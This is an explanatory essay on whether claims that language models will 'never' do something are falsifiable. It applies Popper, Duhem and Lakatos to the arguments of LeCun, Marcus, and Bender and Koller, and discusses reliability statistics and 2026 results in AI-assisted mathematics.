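# Can the claim that language models will never do something be tested? Impossibility arguments and the limits of scaling

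## Language models, scaling and the things they are said never to do

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since about 2020, developers have made them larger and trained them on more data, and their abilities have grown with each round. Some researchers expect this to lead to human-level intelligence or more. Others hold that no language model will ever reason, understand or match a human mind, however large it becomes. A claim that no language model will or could ever do a given thing is an impossibility claim. People make the best-known impossibility claims for quite different reasons, and evaluating them requires some knowledge of how the models work.

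### How a language model works

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "purple" a very low one. Software then picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, so an answer of five hundred tokens takes five hundred forward passes. Researchers call this process autoregressive because each new token depends on the ones before it.

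Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called self-attention calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current position and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", self-attention can carry information about the trophy to the position of "it". A small network then processes the result, and after the last layer the model converts the output into probabilities for the next token. Because the number of layers is fixed, one pass through them, called a forward pass, allows only a limited number of sequential steps of computation, however hard the question. Several theorems about what transformers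 cannot do start from this fact.

What the layers compute depends on the model's parameters, also called weights. These are numbers that set the strength of the model's connections, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. They start out random, and a process called pretraining adjusts them. The training program feeds in a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

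The procedure needs no human labels, so researchers call it self-supervised learning. It can teach a model more than stock phrases, because a model that can do a sum is better at predicting the last line of its working. In a conversation that the American Academy of Arts & Sciences published in 2026, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, described the hope that by training through prediction, a system "can understand the underlying structure of what it is trained on". LeCun is also the most prominent critic of language models, though he objects only to what they predict and not to prediction itself.

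A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, usually on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable. The grader may be a person, an answer key or a program that tests the model's code. The finished model still produces one token at a time, but its training has rewarded success at tasks as well as resemblance to human writing. Anyone who argues from the limits of next-token prediction has to show that the argument still holds after this later training.

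Reinforcement learning works especially well with a chain of thought, intermediate text that a model writes and then reads before it answers. Each token of the chain requires another forward pass, so a long chain allows many more sequential steps than a single pass does. Developers call models trained this way reasoning models; OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first to become widely known. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped lay the groundwork for o1, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that on basically any reasoning benchmark the models do better the longer they think. When the wait eventually becomes too long, developers run many copies in parallel as a team of agents, models that work through a task step by step and can take actions. Brown concedes that a team is less efficient, since no single agent has the whole context.

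Most products also connect the model to a search engine, a place to run code, stored notes, or a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a mathematical argument. A language model combined with tools, memory, checkers or other models is a composite system. It can succeed where the model alone fails, so a claim about one need not hold for the other.

### What scaling means

Scaling a model means increasing its parameters, its training data and the computation used to train it. As a model is scaled, its prediction error falls smoothly, though each further improvement of the same size requires several times the resources of the last. The fall is regular enough that researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to small models and forecast a large model's error before building it. But prediction error is an average over a large amount of text, so it does not show how large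 a model must be to prove a theorem or plan a journey. The claim that falling error will lead to general intelligence is an additional hypothesis, and critics of scaling mostly dispute this hypothesis rather than the measured fall in error.

With reasoning models, the computation used to answer a question has become another axis of scaling, as Liu describes in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on a Stanford lecture by Noam Brown. Liu points out that a single benchmark score does not show how much of this computation a model used, and Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, therefore proposes reporting performance as a curve against computation. A model that fails with a small computation budget might succeed with a larger one, so the failure alone does not show that the model cannot do the task.

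### Denials of a level of intelligence

LeCun's claims are about how far language models can go as a whole. In a lecture on 1 April 2026, he said that an industry with hundreds of billions invested was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and added, "It's complete BS" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). One of his slides read "IF YOU ARE INTERESTED IN HUMAN-LEVEL AI, DON'T WORK ON LLMs" (The Brown Daily Herald, *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field*, 2026). He expects progress by another route, and thinks that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they are on a good path. He has a stake in that route, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build systems around a world model. He defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state of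 the world from its present state and an imagined action.

LeCun's claims about what LLMs can't do vary in scope. While still at Meta, he said that there was "absolutely no way" for "autoregressive LLMs, the type that we know today", to reach human intelligence, as PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence* reported from the CES trade show. In a May 2025 interview, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he ruled out getting there "by just scaling up LLMs". Fortune (2026) reported him saying at Davos that LLMs will never achieve humanlike intelligence, but the word "never" comes from the reporter's paraphrase. Suppose a model reached human level through reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and tools. The broad claim would be false, but the claim about "just scaling up" could still be true, since developers would have done more than scale. At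 the same Davos meeting, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called today's systems "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, which doesn't rule out reaching it later.

LeCun's narrowest claim is that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text," as quoted in English in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. The remark drew fresh attention on 30 November 2026 through a Chinese news report on an interview clip, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) ("LeCun: AI trained on text alone can never reach human-level intelligence"). LeCun supports the claim by comparing the data a large model trains on with the data a child takes in through sight. The model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, which at about three bytes each come to somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old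 has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in that time the optic nerve, at roughly two megabytes a second, has delivered slightly more data than that.

So the child and the model have taken in similar volumes of data, but the child understands physical objects in a way that LeCun argues the model does not. The similar volumes alone don't establish his conclusion, which also assumes that human-level intelligence requires something about space and cause that sight provides and text leaves out. The claim covers only training on text alone, so it doesn't apply to the leading models, which developers now train on images as well.

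Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, denies that language models are a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann from around the end of 2024, he said that his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was about "why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". At a conference in December 2025, he called LLMs "a dress rehearsal" and said "They're not AGI", according to Axios (*Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*). He recommends combining neural networks with classical AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules. It therefore also matters which systems his claim covers, because a language model that works with a symbolic proof checker already goes some way toward that combination.

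Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues go much further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They present a formal proof that making a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the work required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no feasible computer could finish it. If the proof holds for real human cognition, then language models, LeCun's alternative and any other attempt to learn such a system from data will fail.

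### Denials of an inner property

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. They expect such a system to make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but their thesis is about what the system has learned, and good answers do not settle that directly. Like LeCun's remark about text, the thesis does not cover systems that also learn from images or from action.

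Marcus makes a denial of this sort alongside his claim about AGI. He borrows from philosophy the distinction between a term's intension, its abstract meaning, and its extension, the list of things it applies to. The intension of "even number" is its definition, and the extension is 2, 4, 6 and so on. He told Hoffmann that neural networks work on the extension and "are not getting the abstract meaning of anything."

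Marcus's evidence begins with a 1998 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy their input, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never had to produce a final 1. The result is clear for networks with a single hidden layer, but extending it to transformers with hundreds of billions of parameters requires separate evidence. For this, Marcus cites a study by six Apple researchers that, in his account, found the same breakdown far from the training data.

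### Denials of a task

Other claims are about tasks a person could watch a machine do. In 2014, Marcus proposed a "comprehension challenge" in which a system watches a film and answers questions about why the characters acted as they did or why a line is funny. The film must be new, so that no discussion of it can be in the training data, and the system must answer as reliably as an average viewer. He told Hoffmann that he thought the challenge was still beyond the AI of the time and that success would impress him, but he did not say that success was impossible. LeCun points to the lack of a robot that can clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher, and said at Brown University that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their own actions.

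Critics often cite language models' failures at tasks as evidence for broader claims about what the models lack. Language models used to answer river-crossing puzzles (a man, a goat, a boat) with absurd extra trips, and Marcus attributed these mistakes to the models having no real representation of what a man or a boat is. If a later model solves the puzzles, he loses that evidence, but the model might still lack the representation.

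### The case for the other side

Adam Brown, a physicist who leads a group working on Gemini at Google DeepMind, gave the best short statement of the opposing view in a Scientific Controversies debate with LeCun. Pioneer Works released the recording, *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*, in December 2025. According to The Decoder, Brown compared next-token prediction with biological evolution. Evolution follows a simple rule, to leave more offspring, which over enough time produced eyes and brains. Brown argued that a simple rule about reducing prediction error can likewise produce complex abilities at a large enough scale. In support, he said that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers find internal pathways for arithmetic that nobody programmed. He saw no sign that the improvement was levelling off.

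LeCun answered that prediction suits text because a vocabulary is finite, whereas the physical world is continuous and endlessly many things might happen next. He said that attempts to predict video pixel by pixel have failed for twenty years, and that a machine needs to predict in terms of an abstract description of the scene.

The two arguments only partly address each other. Brown's analogy refutes the idea that a simple training goal can only produce a simple mind, but LeCun, who puts his own hopes in prediction, doesn't rely on that idea. The analogy gives no reason to believe that this particular goal and data will lead to human-level intelligence, and Brown's case for that depends on the trend continuing. LeCun's point about pixels is evidence about one way of learning from video. It applies to language models only if the text and other data developers now train them on leave out what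 the pixels contain. Brown and LeCun fundamentally disagree about how much of the world a system can recover from human records of it.

### What the models do in late 2026

The strongest results since that debate have come in mathematics, from composite systems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to Patel, the company used 10,000 agents, which produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. He estimates that a person thinking full time would need about 4,000 years to produce as much. On 6 October OpenAI published a broad range of further mathematical results from an unreleased model. Marcus responded the next day, complaining that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about the system's architecture, training or failure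 rate, so nobody could tell how well the method would carry over to other fields. He did not repeat his claim that scaling had hit a wall. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or else "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" that works only where a computer can check the answer.

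## When a claim that something will never happen can be refuted

Whether a new result refutes a critic's claim about language models depends on the claim's logical form. Karl Popper wrote in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his 1934 book *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that universal statements are "never derivable from singular statements, but can be contradicted by singular statements". A universal statement covers every member of an unlimited class, as "all swans are white" does. No number of white swans proves it, because the next swan might be black, but a single black swan contradicts it.

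Popper called a statement falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not. He used falsifiability to distinguish the statements of empirical science from others, and said explicitly that it was not a test of meaning. An unfalsifiable claim can make sense and even be true, but if it is false, no observation will show that it is.

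"No language model will ever do X" is a universal statement. One model that does X would refute it, but the failure of every model so far does not prove it, because a later model might succeed. Some laws of nature can be put in the same form. The conservation of energy, for example, can be stated as "there is no perpetual motion machine", which a single working machine would refute.

The opposite claim, that some language model will one day do X, is an existential statement, so one success proves it and no failure refutes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as an example: failing to find a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. Likewise, a believer in language models can always look to next year's model. The claim becomes testable once the believer adds a date or a budget, as in "by the end of 2028, a model will do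 X for less than $1,000". A theory can also make an existential claim testable. Chemists searched in vain for element 72, now called hafnium, until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties, and they could then look for an element that had them.

One success may not be enough to refute such a claim. In a later chapter of the same book, titled "Falsifiability", Popper wrote that a few stray observations will hardly lead scientists to reject a theory, and he required an effect that others can reproduce. This matters for language models because software picks their tokens partly at random, and a model that answers sums by guessing single digits will sometimes be right. Anyone who claims that models will never do X should therefore say how reliably a model would have to do it to refute the claim.

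### "Will never" and "cannot"

Philosophers of science often use two spheres to illustrate the difference between claiming that something will never happen and claiming that it cannot. Nobody will ever make a solid ball of gold a kilometre wide, but only because there is too little gold and no reason to try. A ball of uranium-235 that size is ruled out by the laws of physics, because a far smaller mass would set off a nuclear chain reaction and blow itself apart.

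"No language model will ever run a company" might come true because investors lose interest or governments forbid it. The claim that no language model *could* run a company also covers models that nobody will build. One success would refute both claims. If every model ever built failed, the first claim would be true, but the second could still be false. Supporting the second claim also requires an explanation that covers the unbuilt models, such as a theorem about every network of a certain design. Physicists can reject a perpetual motion machine from its blueprint because they have an explanation of this kind.

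Still, most scientists would treat repeated failure under serious testing as some evidence that the next attempt will fail too. Popper was stricter. He said that a theory which has survived severe tests has "proved its mettle", but denied that this makes it even probable. The evidence is stronger the more closely the next attempt resembles the earlier ones. Developers change the size, training and tools of language models every few months, so failures from two years ago are weak evidence about what the next model will do.

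### How impossibility claims escape refutation

Popper conceded that a determined defender can always avoid refutation, for example by adding an ad hoc assumption or changing a definition. Defenders of impossibility claims about language models have four main ways of doing this, and some are easy to use without noticing.

A critic may leave the task undefined. In a 2023 opinion piece in the New York Times, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking and that ChatGPT is not. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), which translates such arguments into computer science terms, distinguishes two readings of the passage. It could mean that a language model will never produce text that looks like the result of moral thinking, which a model's text could refute. Or it could mean that no moral thinking lies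 behind whatever text a model produces, which no test of the model's answers could refute. Guerzhoy considers the second reading more charitable because it doesn't commit Chomsky to unproven mathematics. The same piece also makes a far more testable remark, that such programs may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. Anybody can ask a model what the sentence means, although the words "may well" mean that a correct answer wouldn't strictly refute the remark.

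A critic may also claim that a model lacks some inner property without saying how that property would affect its behavior. *Why Cannot Large Language Models Ever Make True Correct Reasoning?* (Cheng, 2025) asserts that LLMs "can never have the true reasoning ability" and that their apparent reasoning is an illusion of people with vague concepts. A "cannot" claim should come with an explanation, and Cheng's is the models' working principle. According to *Beyond Formalism*, a newsletter essay arguing against the paper, Cheng defines reasoning as a process in which the premises give conclusive and relevant evidence for the conclusion. A language model predicts likely tokens and has no built-in logic to guarantee that its conclusions follow, so on this definition it does not reason.

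Suppose a model then produced a thousand difficult, correct proofs. Cheng could reply that nothing inside the model had guaranteed their correctness, and the claim would stand. If "true" reasoning means reasoning with a guarantee, the claim is plausible, but people mostly don't reason that way either. Mathematicians check proofs because their intuition doesn't guarantee that the proofs are correct. A language model connected to a proof checker also has a guarantee for every proof the checker accepts. Cheng's claim would then have to be about the model without the checker, which is much narrower than a claim about whether AI systems built on language models can reason. If "true" reasoning means something other than a guarantee, Cheng would need to say what someone could observe if a model had it.

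A critic can also avoid refutation by redefining the system after it succeeds. When a model solves a problem by writing and running a program, the critic can say that the program solved it and the language model did not. That distinction may be fair, but the critic has to make it before the result. Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model in advance as any system trained only to predict strings of text, so they can exclude a model that also learned from images without changing their claim.

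Finally, a critic may raise the standard. When a model passes a school exam, the critic may reply that research is the real test of intelligence. The critic may well be right, and it is reasonable to ask for more. But under Popper's rule for changed definitions, the changed system counts as a new one, and scientists must test it afresh. A critic who said that no model would pass the exam was still wrong, and the claim about research is a new one that has not yet survived any tests.

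### Telling fair narrowing from evasion

Changing a claim after a failed prediction is sometimes legitimate. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself. To derive a prediction, a physicist also has to assume that the instruments work, that nothing else is interfering and that various other theories hold. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the physicist can't tell which by logic alone. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all human knowledge in 1951, and argued that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

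Astronomers twice proposed an unseen planet to reconcile Newton's theory with their observations, and were right only the first time. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path the theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they knew of all the planets. They calculated where an unseen one would have to be, and in 1846 found Neptune close to that place. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it.

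Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who had worked alongside Popper in London, turned this sort of history into a criterion in 1970. He judged a series of theories, which he called a research programme, rather than a single statement. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters won't give up and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust to protect it. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if its supporters only explain away results after the fact. Popper applied a similar rule to each added assumption, accepting it only if it made the theory more testable.

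Applying Lakatos's criterion to language models means asking what a critic's revised claim rules out that the old one did not. Suppose a model does a sum that a critic had called impossible, and the critic answers that it must have memorised the sum. The claim becomes narrower and easier to test if the critic adds that the model will therefore fail on sums too long to appear in its training data, but it becomes harder to refute if the critic says only that the model "doesn't really add". Lakatos thought that a degenerating programme could recover, so a few years of bad predictions do not prove that its core idea is false, though they do give other people a reason to stop relying on its predictions.

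### "Three plus five equals"

In an appendix to their paper, Bender and Koller made a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong. They prompted GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, with "Three plus five equals" and generated five continuations. They used a version with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the largest. Four continuations gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other turned into a story without giving a number. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM".

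This sentence contains two claims with very different support. The claim about GPT-2 rests on five random continuations of a single prompt. They show that GPT-2 was unreliable when someone asked in this way, but a different prompt, perhaps with a few solved sums in front, might have worked better. The claim about "any pure LM" is universal, and five samples from one model could hardly support it. It rests instead on an argument:

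1. A system trained only to predict text does not learn what the text means.
2. To complete the sum, a system has to connect the words to something outside language, which Bender and Koller called the world of arithmetic.
3. Therefore no such system will complete the sum.

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, some weeks before Bender and Koller presented theirs at a conference that July. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who experimented with the model at length, describes it as 116 times larger than GPT-2 and able to pick up many tasks from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no further training. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 answered every two-digit addition problem correctly after seeing some solved examples, and about three-quarters of them with no examples. It got about 80% of three-digit additions right but only about a tenth of five-digit ones. Bender and Koller's prediction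 was false, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, which made it a pure language model by their own definition.

Memorisation is not a good defence of the claim. The web contains "three plus five equals eight", but GPT-2 had learned from web text too, and Bender and Koller made no exception for answers that a model had seen before. Memorisation also does not explain the harder sums very well, because OpenAI searched the training data for the three-digit additions in its test and found fewer than 1% of them. A critic in 2020 could still have fairly cited the five-digit results and predicted that no pure language model would ever add long numbers reliably. That narrower claim would have had evidence behind it, and later models could have refuted it.

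It is harder to tell whether the failed prediction refutes the larger thesis because, as Duhem pointed out, a false conclusion shows only that at least one premise is false. Bender and Koller could keep the premise that text alone does not teach meaning and give up the premise that completing a sum requires meaning. Elsewhere in the paper they consider the same move for translation. If a system trained on text alone came to translate as well as the best systems, they wrote, it would seem to contradict their conclusion, but one could also infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This move is consistent, but each time a defender makes it, one fewer task could count against the thesis, and if no task requires meaning, no performance can refute it.

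Guerzhoy deals with this by separating two arguments in the paper. The first is about what a model can learn from a feasible amount of text, and GPT-3's success counts against it. Guerzhoy suggests this success shows either that scaling had not yet reached its limits or that a model can learn something like a world model from observation alone. The second argument is that training on text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". This is a claim about the kind of thing a language model is, so a correct sum does not refute it. Bender and Koller's slides for the paper state this second argument in general terms, and Bender was still using them in a course in 2023, well after GPT-3.

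Guerzhoy also guesses why the prediction seemed safe. GPT-2's wrong answers looked like those of an n-gram model, an older kind of program that predicts the next word from how often it has followed the last few words. Because an n-gram model looks back only a fixed number of words, it can't add two arbitrary numbers, however much text it is trained on. Anyone who thought of GPT-2 as a large n-gram model would expect its successors to fail too. But GPT-2 is a transformer, and the comparison doesn't hold for transformers. In a 2023 study that Guerzhoy cites, even small ones learned to do arithmetic.

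Gwern argues more harshly that models refuted the paper's specific predictions almost at once and that the critics then changed their criteria. This is right about the sum, but most of the paper's other examples are too loosely described to have clearly failed. In one, an octopus that has only overheard messages between two islanders has to help one of them build a coconut catapult. Whether a modern model refutes this depends on what the messages were about, which the story leaves rather open. Bender and Koller also did not change their main thesis, which was about meaning from the start. A fairer complaint is that the thesis lost its clearest testable consequence. To replace it, defenders of the thesis would have to name another task that requires meaning and predict that no pure language model will do it.

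### The same test for optimists

Enthusiasts make claims that are just as hard to refute. In *The Refutability Gap*, the mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026) argues that recent reports of language models reasoning or discovering new science fail Popper's test because outsiders can't check them. Companies keep their training data private, so nobody can tell whether a "discovery" was already in it, perhaps in another language or a different formulation. They also keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Researchers rarely publish their full conversations with the model, which would show how much of the idea came from them. They also seldom report failed attempts or estimate what they could have done without AI. Mossel wants the training method, data, model and complete transcripts made public, together with a tool for searching the data.

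Most of these claims are falsifiable in Popper's sense. For example, a transcript in which a researcher supplies the key step would contradict the claim "The model found this proof without human help." But only the company has the transcript. Mossel says that refutability requires full disclosure, yet a claim can be refutable in principle even if only its author can refute it. That is still a serious defect, since Popper wanted experiments that others could repeat. Some of the vaguer claims are not refutable even in principle. Mossel cites reports that a model shows "some level" of general intelligence, and it is hard to think of an observation that would contradict that.

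Mossel's demands also apply to refutations of the critics. A single success can refute "no language model will ever do X" only if others know that the model did X and did not copy it. His worry about novelty is weakest for famous open problems. When OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, nobody seriously supposed that the answer was already in the training data. His worry about unreported failures applies fully to that result, and Marcus raised much the same worry in October about OpenAI's further results. Failure rates matter little to whether a model *can* do something, but they matter a great deal to any claim that it does so reliably or cheaply.

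Optimists most often avoid refutation by replying that more scale will fix whatever a model gets wrong. Marcus has long complained about this habit, and in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* he accuses company leaders of making the same promises of AGI "year after year". The reply would have been right about "Three plus five equals", because GPT-3 was much larger than GPT-2 and could do the sum. But as a general principle it means that for every task there is some size at which a model will succeed. A failure does not refute that principle, because a larger model might do better, and there are always other tasks, so successes can't prove it either. Popper advised scientists to disregard a similar excuse, the bare promise that someone will one day derive the missing result from the old theory.

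An optimist can make a prediction easier to test by naming the task, the amount of computation and the expected score before anyone trains the model. Scaling laws already allow this for prediction error. Nobody has a comparably dependable formula for whether a model will be able to run a laboratory or a company, so a claim that scaling will produce these abilities needs at least a deadline.

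## What counts as a language model, and what counts as being able

Critics and enthusiasts both stretch two terms in the claim "No language model will ever do X." "Language model" can mean the network alone or a product that combines it with code, search and other models. "Do" can mean succeeding once, usually or every time.

### From one forward pass to a team of agents

A language model can't multiply two twelve-digit numbers in a single forward pass, because a pass produces one token and the product has 23 or 24 digits. A fairer test lets the model write the whole answer but no intermediate steps. The last digit is then easy, since it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. But a digit in the middle depends on nearly every digit of both numbers. The model has to compute each of these middle digits within its fixed number of layers, and it will usually get some of them wrong.

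With a chain of thought, the model can do long multiplication the way a schoolchild would. This takes 144 single-digit multiplications and a long addition, but each step is small. The model now counts as able to multiply the numbers if it makes no mistakes along the way.

If the model can also run code, it writes a one-line program and the answer is right almost every time. The computer does the arithmetic, but the model still has to recognise that the question calls for multiplication, copy the digits correctly and write a program that runs.

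Suppose someone photographs the two numbers on a blackboard or reads them aloud. A text-only model fails however well it multiplies, because it never receives the digits. Many current models accept pictures and some accept sound, which they convert into lists of numbers and process alongside the text. People still call them language models, though Bender and Koller's definition excludes them. When such a model gets the product wrong, a tester has to find out whether it multiplied incorrectly or misidentified a digit.

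Finally, a hundred copies of the model could work without code but with a proof checker that rejects every wrong product. If each copy is right one time in twenty, the group will find the correct product about 99% of the time, although no copy has improved. This arrangement isn't useful for multiplication, because checking a product takes as much work as computing it, but it makes sense for mathematical proofs, which are usually far easier to check than to find.

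Real teams of agents also divide the work. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the transcript of one agent in a larger session on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are central to the study of prime numbers. Another copy of Claude had told the agent which idea to develop. In three and a half hours and 53 tool calls, the agent found that the idea didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. Anyone who claims that a language model can't choose its own approach would have to say whether "language model" means the agent, the copy that instructed it or the whole session.

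The result of a test depends on which system is tested, so a claim has to specify the system in advance. For example, "No language model will multiply twelve-digit numbers without running code" excludes systems that run code to get the answer.

### Once in many tries, or every time

If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding every time is p^k. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. A model that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 0.6% chance of succeeding in all 100. By trying many times and posting one result online, an enthusiast can show a success from a model that nearly always fails, and a critic can show a failure from one that nearly always succeeds.

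Whether one success is enough depends on how easily someone can recognise it. A mathematician with a proof checker can easily discard 99 bad attempts, but a hospital that uses a model to calculate doses can't.

Repeated failure also doesn't show that a model's success rate is zero. If n independent tries all fail, the true rate is probably below about 3/n. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the success rate at which n tries would all fail only 5% of the time. After 300 failures, the rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a team of 10,000 agents, the number OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, would succeed about a hundred times with one try each. The 3/n approximation is too crude for Bender and Koller's five attempts to get GPT-2 to add three and five, but solving the equation exactly gives an upper bound of 45%.

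Even this bound covers only the setup the tester used. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that bring out what a model can do, and it can greatly change the success rate. A few solved sums in the prompt made GPT-3 reliable at two-digit addition. Further training can have a larger effect, though at some point it creates an ability instead of revealing one. Fifty examples that show a model the format of the answer probably reveal something it could already do, while a million solved problems probably teach it something new. There is no sharp line between the two, so anyone who claims that a model can't do something should say how much extra training they allow.

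Psychologists have a similar problem with people, so they distinguish performance, what someone does on a given occasion, from competence, the underlying knowledge or capacity. A tired reader who misreads a word still knows how to read. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between humans and machines often neglect this distinction, and that a fair comparison puts similar constraints on both. In one of his examples, a vision program confidently gives a label such as "penguin" to images that look like meaningless patterns to people. The program had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when experimenters gave people the same kind of choice, people often picked the program's label too.

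The distinction is easy to abuse, because an enthusiast can blame every failure on performance and a critic can dismiss every success as performance without competence. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin offer a way to limit this. They say a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Roughly, a model "tries" when its setup directs its output at the task, which doesn't require intentions. A failure caused by a misleading prompt therefore doesn't count against the model, and a lucky guess doesn't show a capability because success must be reliable. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper about improving training data, uses a similar working definition. It treats a capability as a stable pattern of results over groups of similar test items, so one failed item is "an observation rather than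 a diagnosis".

Harding and Sharadin's definition doesn't say what success rate counts as reliable, so someone still has to choose a figure.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google researchers released in November, shows how much the choice of figure matters. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. At least three of four people had to answer the original correctly, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The models also worked without tools, so the scores describe the models rather than composite systems.

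Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers to each question. If five of the six are right, the single-try score is 83%. The chance that four answers drawn from the six include a right one is 100%, but the chance that all four are right is 33%. For their strictest score, they required four right answers to every question in a family, sixteen in all.

The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the strictest score they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them reached 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra. All five got at least one right answer in every family, but this proves little about competence, because sixteen guesses at a number between one and five will nearly always include the right one.

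The errors were concentrated in certain questions. If a model had a 97% chance on every question and its errors were independent, it would get all sixteen answers right only 61% of the time. The best models did far better than that, so they must be getting the same questions wrong repeatedly, which looks more like a missing skill than random slips. Kelly and colleagues found 73% of the wrong answers in visual perception. Giving the models more computation for reasoning helped much less there than on text, since a longer chain of thought can't do much for a model that has misread the picture.

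These scores don't show how often models fail at easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. The scores also don't show that people are better. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, a lower rate than the best models achieved on the full set. The researchers attributed every human miss to the person's own error, and nobody would conclude from those misses that the people couldn't count. Firestone's demand for fairness applies here, though the comparison is loose because people weren't tested on the variants or asked the same question six times.

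A critic could fairly say that no model tested in November 2026 answered all of these questions reliably. That claim is about reliability at a particular time, and it is compatible with models from the same companies doing things that no person had ever done.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. The zeros are the inputs at which the function equals zero, and they determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

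The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two programs confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) provide separate checks that readers can repeat. Both confirm that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

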